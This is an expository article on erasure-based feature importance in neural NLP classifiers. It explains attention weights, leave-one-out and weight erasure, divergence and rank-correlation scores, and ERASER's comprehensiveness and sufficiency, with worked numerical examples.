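# Erasure-based feature importance in neural NLP models, and how well attention weights agree with it

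## Attention weights and the claim that they explain predictions

Erasure-based feature importance methods measure how much parts of a text matter to a neural network. A researcher removes a word from the input, or sets some quantity inside the network to zero, and records how much the output changes. Attention weights seem to offer an easier way to answer the same question, because many networks in natural language processing (NLP) already compute them. The weights are nonnegative numbers, one for each word, that sum to 1, and anyone can display them by shading the words of the text. Since 2019, researchers have compared the two to find out whether attention weights explain predictions, usually treating erasure as the standard. Most of the early evidence comes from small text classifiers.

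### The attentive classifier

Attention entered NLP through machine translation. Earlier translation networks packed the whole source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a separate vector for every source word and had the network compute a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. The classifiers used in the later debate over whether attention weights explain predictions compute this kind of average once per text. They suit that debate because they contain a single attention mechanism, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*; a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, contains many.

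Suppose a film review has T words. A lookup table turns word t into a vector x_t. An encoder then reads x_1 to x_T and produces one vector h_t for each position. In most of the early studies the encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so h_t carries information from other words as well as from word t. The rest takes four lines:

e_t = v · tanh(W h_t + b)

α_t = exp(e_t) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_T))

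h_α = α_1 h_1 + … + α_T h_T

ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

The first line is the scoring function, which gives each position a score e_t. W, b and v are trained parameters, and tanh maps each entry of a vector into the range −1 to 1. The second line is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights. Exponentiation makes the weights positive, and division makes them sum to 1. The third line averages the encoder's vectors using those weights. In the last line, a linear layer with trained coefficients θ reduces the average to a single number, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts it to the probability that the review is positive.

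In tasks with a second text, such as question answering, a term computed from the question (the query) replaces b. With a single text, designers either train a fixed vector as the query or drop the term. The main alternative to this "additive" scoring is the scaled dot product, which multiplies h_t by the query and divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, reports that the two forms generally give the same results. Training fits all these parameters together, ordinarily using only the correct label and no information about which words a person would have underlined.

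Take the review "a dull but moving film", with invented values for the scores and for θ · h_t:

| | a | dull | but | moving | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score e_t | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| exp(e_t) | 1.00 | 7.39 | 1.65 | 12.18 | 2.72 |
| attention weight α_t | 0.040 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.489 | 0.109 |
| θ · h_t | 0.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| α_t (θ · h_t) | 0.01 | −0.59 | 0.05 | 1.47 | 0.05 |

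The exponentials sum to 24.94, and dividing each one by this sum gives the weights. Because the last layer is linear, applying θ to the average is the same as averaging the values θ · h_t, so the bottom row adds up to θ · h_α = 0.99. The logistic function turns this into ŷ = 0.73, so the classifier gives the review a 73% chance of being positive.

### Why people read the weights as importance

Attention weights are usually presented as a heatmap, which shades each word according to its weight. In a heatmap of the five words, "moving" is the darkest and "dull" is second, but noticeably lighter. A reader will conclude that these two words determined the prediction and that "moving" outweighed "dull". In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) print a heatmap of a negative film review in which "waste" stands out, and they concede that it is tempting to hold that word responsible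 for the model's prediction.

Researchers have read attention weights as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid of English words against French words, and took the bright cells to mark the source positions that mattered more for each translated word. Their examples are persuasive. For "European Economic Area", the bright cells pair "zone" with "Area", skipping two words, as French word order requires. For "the man", the article "l'" has weight on both English words, which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun after it. Anyone who knows both languages can check such a grid against their own idea of which word translates which.

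A classifier offers no such check, but researchers interpreted its attention weights the same way. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) applied attention to words and then to sentences. They called α_t a "normalized importance weight" and claimed that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the weights on "good" clustered near zero for one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while the weights on "bad" showed the opposite pattern. Heatmaps highlighted "delicious" and "amazing". This is decent evidence that the weights respond to context and highlight words a person would also choose. However, none of these analyses changes a word or a weight in a given review to see how the predicted rating responds. The closest comparison replaces attention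 with a plain average over all positions, which lowers accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points on six datasets. This shows that the trained weights help somewhat overall, but not what drove any one prediction.

Later work often dropped this caution. *Interpretable Structure-aware Document Encoders with Hierarchical Attention* (2019) presents a classifier that correctly labelled the Wikipedia article on Hugo Bastidas as being about an artist. The attention weights were highest on the section about his career, and the paper treats this as showing which parts of the document influence the prediction. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls attention weights "a direct indication" of what the model finds most important, but reports a few lines later that researchers dispute this.

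As a summary of common opinion, Jain and Wallace quote the sentence, "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models." It comes from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). The quotation leaves out a restriction, which is that the claim holds "at least" for tasks in which the model aligns inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarisation, but not film review classification. The remark is also an aside in a paper that proposes erasure, which Li and colleagues recommend partly because it works where attention is poorly suited. Even for translation, *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) found that attention does not always coincide with word alignment, because some of the weight goes to context words that influence the translation.

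Jain and Wallace state the underlying assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for the model's output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested it. The formulas show how much has to hold for the assumption to be true.

For attention weights to explain a prediction in terms of words, h_t would first have to represent word t. In a BiLSTM it does so only loosely. Bahdanau and colleagues describe each of their encoder's vectors as containing information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around its position. In the example, the vector at "film" may contain much of the information the encoder took from "moving", so a weight on that vector is a weight on a mixture. Bastings and Filippova's central objections include this one, that attention weights belong to one point in the computation and the words may already have mixed by then. The objection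 does not apply to the simple encoders Jain and Wallace used for contrast, because these compute h_t from word t alone.

The weight would also have to determine how much a position contributes, and the bottom row of the table shows why it need not. "Film" has well over 1.5 times the weight of "but", yet the two contribute the same 0.05, because the vector at "but" affects the prediction more strongly. Weights also have no sign, so the heatmap doesn't show that "dull" pushed the probability down while "moving" pushed it up.

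Finally, a heatmap scores each word separately, as if words contributed independently to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They report that the field relies on this assumption, but they do not endorse it. It plainly fails for a phrase like "not bad". Erasing one word at a time has the same problem, so this weakness does not favour either method.

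### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even if attention weights do not explain a model's predictions, a heatmap of them can be useful for some purposes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two standards that earlier papers often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because its plausibility gives the judge reason to rely on it.

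They also show how easily a test of whether explanations are useful can be mistaken for a test of whether they are faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would get better at telling when to trust the model, because heatmaps that highlight content words accompany correct answers, even though none of the heatmaps reflect how the model made its predictions. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't work either, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

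Studies with human judges therefore test only plausibility, and their results for attention are mixed. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) asked people whether the three highest-weighted words in each of 200 samples were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was above 0.8). Bibal and colleagues, who summarise the study in their survey, take this as a sign that such words can make a plausible explanation. However, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found that on several datasets a significant amount of attention fell on punctuation. More recently, *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) examines the plausibility of attention in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

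The distinction between faithful and plausible explanation also explains why the best-known exchange in this literature was less of a direct disagreement than its titles suggest. Jain and Wallace asked about faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on which kind one wants, and that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". In their view, neither paper affected work that used heatmaps as plausible rationales. A comparison between attention and erasure can test only faithfulness, because erasure involves only the model and its output, not a reader.

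Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is an approximation, so it will depart from what the model did on some inputs, and a critic who looks hard enough can always find a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. On that view, a single case of disagreement between attention and erasure means little, and comparisons should measure how much the two disagree and where.

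### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Jain and Wallace measured it with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Take every pair of words in a text and check whether the two measures put them in the same order. Without ties,

tau = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / all pairs.

Tau ranges from −1, for exactly reversed rankings, to 1, for identical ones. In the example, the attention weights give the order moving, dull, film, but, a. Suppose another measure gives dull, moving, but, film, a. Of the ten pairs that five words make, the two rankings order eight the same way and reverse two ("moving" and "dull", and "film" and "but"), so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

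Two rankings order each pair of words either the same way or in opposite ways, so the share ordered the same way is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0 means 50%, as expected by chance. Jain and Wallace found an average tau of 0.34 between attention weights and leave-one-out scores (the change in output when one word is removed) for one class of a sentiment dataset. This means the two measures order about 67% of word pairs the same way and the rest in opposite ways.

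That correlation sounds poor, and it may be, but tau is a crude measure here because it counts every pair of words equally. The film reviews in IMDB, another of Jain and Wallace's datasets, average 179 words. A review of that length has 15,931 pairs, only 178 of which include its most important word. Many of the others compare two unimportant words, whose order is largely noise. Two measures could therefore agree perfectly on the handful of words that matter and still produce a modest tau. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and they point out that comparing only the top few words raises the question of how many to include. Statistical significance helps little, because the test only establishes that tau differs from zero, and in a long text even a weak correlation passes.

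### What remains in dispute

Bibal and colleagues found a large literature in which papers rarely engage with one another. Most studies use one or two tasks chosen by their authors, and the encoders differ between studies. The answer seems to vary with the task. The case for attention as an explanation is weaker when the model classifies a single text than when it relates one text to another. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate, while Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention in transformers are incorrect.

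The survey observes that researchers usually judge the faithfulness of attention by comparing it with another importance measure as though that measure were the truth, although several of these measures can themselves be misleading. Jain and Wallace had already cautioned against treating the measures they used, gradients and leave-one-out scores, as "ground truth". Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed much else in Jain and Wallace's paper, but they found its experiments comparing attention with these measures convincing and did not re-examine them.

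The remaining questions are whether attention weights rank the words of a text the same way erasure does and, where they don't, whether the mismatch is evidence against attention or against erasure.

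## How importance is measured by erasing inputs

An erasure score compares two runs of the same trained model, one on the intact text and one with something missing. Write f(x) for the model's output on text x. The importance of a part i is then

importance(i) = D( f(x), f(x without i) ),

where D is some measure of how far the output moved. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this scheme in 26 published explanation methods. They showed that three decisions specify any of them: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it condenses the results into an explanation. The decisions look like technicalities, but they can change which words come out as important, and so how well attention agrees with erasure, even in a text of three words.

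### Choosing what to erase

Li and colleagues erased single dimensions of the word vectors, units in the hidden layers, and whole words. In one experiment, they trained small networks on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, using pretrained 50-dimensional word vectors (GloVe), then set one dimension at a time to zero. Dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 dominated instead. With both removed, tagging accuracy was 0.914, compared with 0.912 with all 50 dimensions. Performance worsened most clearly in predicting word frequency, which correlates with both dimensions, as the error rose from 0.349 to 0.413.

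So the trained network relied heavily on dimension 31, even though the task hardly required it. An erasure score measures how much one trained model relies on a part, not how much information that part carries or whether a model trained without it would perform worse.

The debate over attention mostly concerns two kinds of erasure. In leave-one-out, the researcher deletes word t and runs the whole model again on the shorter text x₋t. Jain and Wallace score the result as

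LOO_t = TVD( ŷ(x), ŷ(x₋t) ),

where TVD is the total variation distance, defined below. The encoder reads the shortened text and the attention layer computes new weights, so the score includes every route by which the word affects the output, including its influence on the vectors of neighbouring words.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erase attention weights instead. They keep every encoder vector as it was, set the weight at position i to zero, and rescale the others so that they sum to 1 again:

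α′_i = 0, and α′_t = α_t / (1 − α_i) for every other t.

To erase a set of positions, Serrano and Smith subtract the sum of the erased weights in the denominator. Only the last layer has to run again. They chose this point in the network to separate the attention layer from the encoder before it, and describe their test as the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet. The test erases the vector at position i rather than the word itself, and in a BiLSTM, neighbouring vectors may still contain information about that word.

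Leave-one-out and weight erasure give the same result when the encoder reads each word separately and the query is fixed. Deleting a word then leaves the other scores e_t unchanged, so the softmax over the remaining words gives exactly the rescaled weights.

### Choosing what to put in its place

Removing a word means giving the model a different input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) base their account in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* on this point. They hold that a feature is important only by comparison with a counterfactual input in which something uninformative replaces it. Anyone measuring importance this way therefore has to choose the replacement.

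The simplest way to erase a word is to delete it and close the gap. This can make the sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "not a good film". Another way is to keep the position and set the word's vector to zero. The zero vector is still a point in the space of word vectors, so the network may not treat it as neutral. A third option is to replace the word with a special mask token. Some models, including BERT, are pretrained with such a token, but fine-tuning on the task does not necessarily include it. In transformers, one can also leave the text unchanged and edit the attention mask so that the network ignores the position.

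The most principled choice is also the most expensive. Instead of one replacement, the researcher averages the model's output over all the words w that could fill the gap, each weighted by its probability given the rest of the text:

f(x without t) = Σ_w P(w | x₋t) · f(x with w at position t).

Covert and colleagues argue that only this approach, marginalising with the conditional distribution, is consistent with the axioms of probability, and they prove that several replacements that need less computation approximate it. However, it doesn't quite measure how much the classifier depends on a word. If the context makes "dull" almost certain, the average will hardly differ from the original output, and "dull" will score near zero even if the classifier depends on it heavily.

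*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages every result over three erasure methods: deletion, a mask token and zeroed attention weights. Averaging reduces the influence of any one method's quirks, but it hides how much the three disagree. Any method that produces odd text is also open to the objection that the model never learned to handle such inputs.

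Researchers who erase an attention weight rescale the remaining weights instead of inserting a replacement. Serrano and Smith do this because the averaged vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during training. If they erase every position, no weight remains to rescale, so they substitute the zero vector.

### Scoring the change in output

Suppose the model gives each class i a probability p_i before the erasure and q_i after it. Jain and Wallace measure the change by total variation distance,

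TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|,

which runs from 0 to 1. With two classes it is simply the change in the probability of either one. Serrano and Smith use the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p ‖ m) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / m_i),

which runs from 0, for identical distributions, to ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that share no class. They also record decision flips, cases in which the most probable class after the erasure is no longer the one before it.

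Take the review "a dull film" and a classifier that outputs the probability p that a review is negative. Let the attention weights be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and let the values θ · h_t, each position's push towards "negative", be 0, 3 and 1. The weighted sum is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, so p = σ(1.8) = 0.858. Erasing the weight on "dull" leaves weights of 0.4 on "a" and 0.6 on "film". The sum falls to 0.6 and p to 0.646. Treating each word this way gives:

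| | a | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention weight α_t | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| θ · h_t | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| p after erasing the weight | 0.905 | 0.646 | 0.895 |
| TVD | 0.047 | 0.212 | 0.037 |
| JSD between outputs | 0.0026 | 0.031 | 0.0016 |

Attention ranks the words in the order "dull", "film", "a". Erasure ranks them "dull", "a", "film" under both TVD and JSD. Two of the three word pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, even though both rankings put "dull" first.

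The disagreement comes entirely from the rescaling. "A" pushes the prediction in neither direction, but when it is erased, rescaling redistributes its weight to the other two words, mostly to "dull", and p rises. Without rescaling, erasing "a" would change nothing, p would be 0.574 without "dull" and 0.818 without "film", and the ranking would match attention exactly, with a tau of 1. Serrano and Smith have a good reason for rescaling, but this choice can greatly affect such correlations.

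TVD and JSD also don't show whether erasing a word raised or lowered the classifier's confidence in its answer. Erasing "dull" lowers it and erasing "a" or "film" raises it, but all three scores are positive. Decision flips are an even coarser measure, because no single erasure brings p below 0.5 and all three words therefore score zero. Even erasing all three together only brings p to exactly 0.5.

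Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, divide each leave-one-out score by the sum of the scores in the text:

D(x_i) = |ŷ − ŷ₋i| / Σ_k |ŷ − ŷ₋k|.

The result sums to 1, as attention weights do, which lets the researchers examine how concentrated the importance is. They define the same score for the encoder's vectors. In the example, the normalised scores for "a", "dull" and "film" are 0.16, 0.72 and 0.12, against attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Normalising doesn't change the ranking, and therefore tau, but it removes the overall size of the effects. A text in which no single word matters much can then have the same normalised scores as one in which a single word decides the outcome.

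The two best-known papers apply JSD to different things. Serrano and Smith compute it between output distributions. Jain and Wallace compute it between attention distributions when they look for alternative weights that leave the output nearly unchanged, and they use TVD for outputs. For example, erasing the weight on "dull" changes the attention weights from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.4, 0, 0.6), a JSD of 0.216, while the JSD between the output distributions is only 0.031. A large JSD can also support opposite conclusions. After Serrano and Smith's erasure, it means that the erased weight mattered, but in Jain and Wallace's experiment, it means that very different weights would have produced nearly the same output.

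### Li and colleagues' relative score

Li and colleagues scored erasures differently, by the loss on the correct label. For an example e with correct label c they define S(e, c) = −log P(c), and they print the importance of a dimension d as

I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ_e [S(e, c) − S(e, c, ¬d)] / S(e, c),

where S(e, c, ¬d) is the loss after the erasure and E is the set of examples. For words they use the same formula and average over the test examples that contain the word.

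The sign in this formula does not fit their results. Under the formula, harmful erasures, which raise the loss, should receive negative scores, and no score should exceed 1. Their tables give harmful erasures positive scores, some as high as 104. Li and colleagues call S a log-likelihood, but removing the minus sign from its definition to match that name would not resolve the mismatch, because the sign cancels in the ratio. The tables fit the reversed numerator, [S(e, c, ¬d) − S(e, c)] / S(e, c). Scores from this version have no upper limit and cannot fall below −1, the score for an erasure that removes the loss completely. The most negative score they list is −0.93.

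The scores have no upper limit, which matters when interpreting Li and colleagues' results. These come from three classifiers trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews with five grades of sentiment. The BiLSTM gives its highest scores to "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful", which are convincing choices. Scores also tend to be higher in more sophisticated networks. "Greatest" scores 9.5 in the BiLSTM, 5.6 in an LSTM that reads in one direction and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network. There are exceptions, such as "hated", which scores higher in the plain network than in the one-directional LSTM. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the BiLSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words, and they suggest that the gates in LSTMs are the reason.

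Because the score divides by the original loss, a high score may reflect a network that was already very confident rather than one that depends more on the word. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.999 to 0.9, the loss rises about 105-fold and the score is 104, the same as for "masterpiece". A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 changes the prediction far more but scores 1.4. A single example on which the network was very confident can also dominate an average. The BiLSTM was the most accurate of the three networks (0.526, against 0.501 and 0.453) and may well have been the most confident.

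The score also depends on the correct label, whatever the model predicted. If "a dull film" is a negative review, erasing the weight on "dull" scores 1.86. If the label is positive and the model is wrong, the same erasure scores −0.47, because it moves the model towards the right answer. This helps find errors. The words with the most negative scores include "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" and "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", where a strong word had pushed the BiLSTM towards the wrong label. The score is less suitable for explaining a prediction, because the model doesn't have the correct label when it makes one. Later work on attention calculates the score from the model's own output instead.

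### Erasing several words at once

Single-word scores can understate importance when words repeat each other's information. For example, suppose the words in "dull boring film" have attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and θ · h_t values of 3, 3 and 0, and the classifier gives p = 0.917. Erasing the weight on either adjective alone changes p by 0.036, but erasing both changes it by 0.417. The single-word scores alone would suggest that nothing in the text matters much. Serrano and Smith suggest that this redundancy partly explains why erasing the single highest attention weight so rarely changed a decision in their experiments.

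One remedy is to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. If L_e is the label that the model gives to text e, Li and colleagues seek

min |D| such that L_(e−D) ≠ L_e,

where D is the set of removed words. Here the model's own label is the reference, not the correct one. A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to try, so they train a second network to choose the words by reinforcement learning. It goes through the text and decides for each word whether to keep it. If the label changes, the reward is 1/|D|, so that shorter deletions earn more, and otherwise it is zero. A penalty on switching between keeping and removing favours unbroken phrases. The original classifier stays fixed throughout.

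Li and colleagues tried this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, with classifiers that predict a rating from 1 to 5 for one aspect of the hotel, such as rooms or location. In the samples they print, the search picks out phrases about the relevant aspect. It had to delete more words to change the decisions of a BiLSTM than those of a memory network with attention, and for the BiLSTM it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. They take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model, but the evidence is thin, with only four sample reviews and no counts. The BiLSTM was also a weak classifier, with 29.8% accuracy on room ratings, where guessing among the five ratings would give 20%. Because the search is approximate, the sets it finds may also be larger than the true minimum.

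Serrano and Smith use the same idea to test rankings of attention weights. They erase weights from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision flips. If another ranking regularly flips the decision with fewer erasures, the first ranking is a poor guide to importance. They exclude texts whose decision never changes, such as "a dull film" above.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used scores for sets of words come from a benchmark, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, which collected seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. An explanation in ERASER is a *rationale*, a selection r of words from the text x. Let m(x)_j be the probability that the model gives to class j, the class it predicts for the full text. Then

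comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j.

Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency measures how much it loses when given only the rationale, so a low score is good, despite the name. Suppose that the classifier in the "a dull film" example processes each word separately and that the rationale is "dull". Removing "dull" lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.858 to 0.646, so comprehensiveness is 0.212. With "dull" alone, its confidence is σ(3) = 0.953, which is higher than with all three words, so sufficiency is −0.094. Both scores can be negative, unlike TVD.

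Attention weights give every word a score, so DeYoung and colleagues have to choose how many of the top-ranked words to use. One method uses the average number of words that people marked in that dataset. The other takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averages the scores. With the second method, they compared attention weights with gradients, a random order, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The classifier combined BERT, a BiLSTM and an attention layer. The table gives their results for film reviews, FEVER (checking claims against source texts) and e-SNLI (natural language inference).

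| | Films: compr. | Films: suff. | FEVER: compr. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On FEVER, attention weights did about as well as a random order, and on e-SNLI their sufficiency was worse than random. Gradients and LIME both had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets. Yet on five of the seven, attention agreed best with the words people had marked, which fits the view that its heatmaps are more plausible than faithful. LIME's lead may not come from greater faithfulness, because LIME builds its scores by perturbing the text, which gives it an advantage on comprehensiveness, a metric that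 also perturbs the text.

Researchers still use both scores, and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls them widely adopted. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes them for large language models by removing or keeping the top 10% to 50% of tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) computes them for six models. One of the methods it evaluates is occlusion, which masks a token and records the change in a target such as the log-probability of a generated token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) prefers softer perturbations to removing tokens entirely.

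Papers define comprehensiveness and sufficiency differently, so a sufficiency of 0.1 may be very good in one paper and very poor in another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed predictions instead of measuring the change in probability. Its comprehensiveness is how often the prediction changes when the top k words are removed, and its sufficiency is how often the prediction stays the same when only those words are kept, so high sufficiency is good. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the scores to generated text and looks for high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the reverse of ERASER on both scores.

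### Why erasure became the reference

Erasure is an intervention, so a leave-one-out score of 0.2 means that the model's output changes by 0.2 when the word is removed. An attention weight of 0.2 has no such interpretation. Jain and Wallace give this as their reason for comparing attention with erasure and gradients, which they say measure importance "with known semantics". Covert and colleagues trace the logic of erasure to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect and attributes the difference in outcome to it.

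Erasure needs no human labels, except for scores such as Li and colleagues', which use the correct answer. Serrano and Smith point out that an explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong, so a test of faithfulness should not depend on the true label. Leave-one-out works on any model that gives an output, with or without attention, but it needs one extra run per word.

Leave-one-out scores have a clear meaning, but that does not make them the right standard. They measure how the model's output changes on an altered text that nobody wrote. In "dull boring film", the score of 0.036 for each adjective is correct but poorly explains why the model called the review negative. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question. For Serrano and Smith, the gold standard would be the smallest set of attention weights whose erasure flips the decision, but none of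 the rankings they test is certain to find it. A low correlation with leave-one-out scores therefore shows only that attention weights do not predict the effect of removing single words. Concluding that they fail to explain the prediction requires the further assumption that an explanation should predict this effect.

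## What the mathematics predicts about agreement between attention and erasure

In the attentive classifier, a short formula gives the effect of erasing one attention weight, so it is possible to work out how closely attention and erasure ought to agree before running any experiment. Write v_t for θ · h_t, which measures how hard position t pushes the prediction. The logit, the number that the logistic function turns into a probability, is then

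z = α_1 v_1 + … + α_T v_T.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, write the logit the same way and call v_t a word's polarity score.

### The effect of erasing one weight

Erasing the weight at position i removes α_i v_i from the sum, and rescaling divides what remains by 1 − α_i. The new logit is (z − α_i v_i)/(1 − α_i). Subtracting z gives

change in z = α_i/(1 − α_i) · (z − v_i).

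The formula requires a linear output layer. It assumes nothing about the encoder, because weight erasure leaves the encoder's vectors alone, and with several classes it holds for each class's logit separately. For "a dull film", with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, pushes of 0, 3 and 1, and z = 1.8, it gives:

| | a | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_i/(1 − α_i) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| z − v_i | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
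| change in z | +0.45 | −1.20 | +0.34 |
| new p | 0.905 | 0.646 | 0.895 |

The probabilities match those found earlier by rerunning the last layer. The table also shows why "a" outranks "film" under erasure despite its smaller attention weight. "A" pushes in neither direction, so it is far from the average of 1.8, while "film" is fairly close to that average.

Attention and erasure would rank words identically if every v_i were equally far from z. If a word's push equals z, erasing its weight does not change the prediction, however large the weight is. For example, if "film" had a push of 5 instead of 1, z would be 3, the same as the push of "dull". Erasing "dull" would then not change the prediction, even though "dull" has half of the attention.

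The change in z also equals α_i (u_i − v_i), where u_i is the rescaled average of the other positions' pushes. Since u_i lies between the smallest and largest pushes in the text, erasing a weight changes the logit by at most that weight times the range of the pushes. Attention gives no similar lower bound, so erasing a large weight may have little effect. Similarly, Serrano and Smith observed that even large differences in attention often came with almost no difference in effect.

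The formula also shows when erasure flips a decision. If z is positive, the new logit is negative only when the erased position's contribution, α_i v_i, is greater than z, which means that the remaining positions together favour the other class. Erasing "dull" from "a dull film" does not flip the decision, because "dull" contributes 1.5 of the total 1.8.

### Why confident predictions give small scores

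The Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks these effects further. For a small change d in the logit, p changes by about Δ = p(1 − p)d, because p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic function. The midpoint m between the two output distributions is Δ/2 away from each, and a KL divergence over such a small distance is approximately (Δ/2)²/(2p(1 − p)). The JSD averages two of these, so

JSD ≈ Δ²/(8p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p)d²/8.

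The approximation gives 0.0018 for "film" (exact value 0.0016) and 0.0031 for "a" (exact value 0.0026). It is poor for "dull", giving 0.022 when the exact value is 0.031, because the change is large and moves p towards 0.5, where the logistic function is steeper.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the score depend on the classifier's initial confidence. A logit change of 1.2 gives a JSD of about 0.045 at p = 0.5 but 0.0018 at p = 0.99, about 25 times less. The score also depends on the square of d, so an erasure with half the effect on the logit gets a quarter of the score. For several classes, the approximation becomes one eighth of the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. This variance is small whenever one class has nearly all the probability.

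Within a text, p(1 − p) is the same for every word, so the model's confidence hardly affects the ranking or Kendall's tau. Confidence matters when researchers pool many texts and plot JSD against attention, as Serrano and Smith do. Some of the points near zero will come from texts on which the model was very sure, and these points are weak evidence about whether attention found the right position. Total variation distance has the same weakness in a milder form, because it is approximately p(1 − p)|d| and does not square the change.

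### Deleting a word instead of its weight

When the encoder reads each word separately and the query doesn't depend on the deleted word, deleting the word is equivalent to erasing its weight, so the formula above also applies to leave-one-out scores. In natural language inference, Jain and Wallace compute the query from the hypothesis and attend to the premise, so for their simple encoder the equivalence holds when they delete a premise word. It fails if the model encodes each word's position, because deletion shifts the words that follow. It also fails if a mask token replaces the word, because the mask has its own weight and push.

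A BiLSTM breaks the equivalence more thoroughly. Deleting word i changes the other positions' pushes from v_t to v′_t and their weights from the rescaled values w_t = α_t/(1 − α_i) to some new values α′_t. The logit then changes by

α_i/(1 − α_i) · (z − v_i) + Σ w_t (v′_t − v_t) + Σ (α′_t − w_t) v′_t,

where both sums run over the remaining words. The first term is the weight-erasure effect. The sums measure how the deletion alters the other vectors and the attention they receive, and nothing ties their size to α_i.

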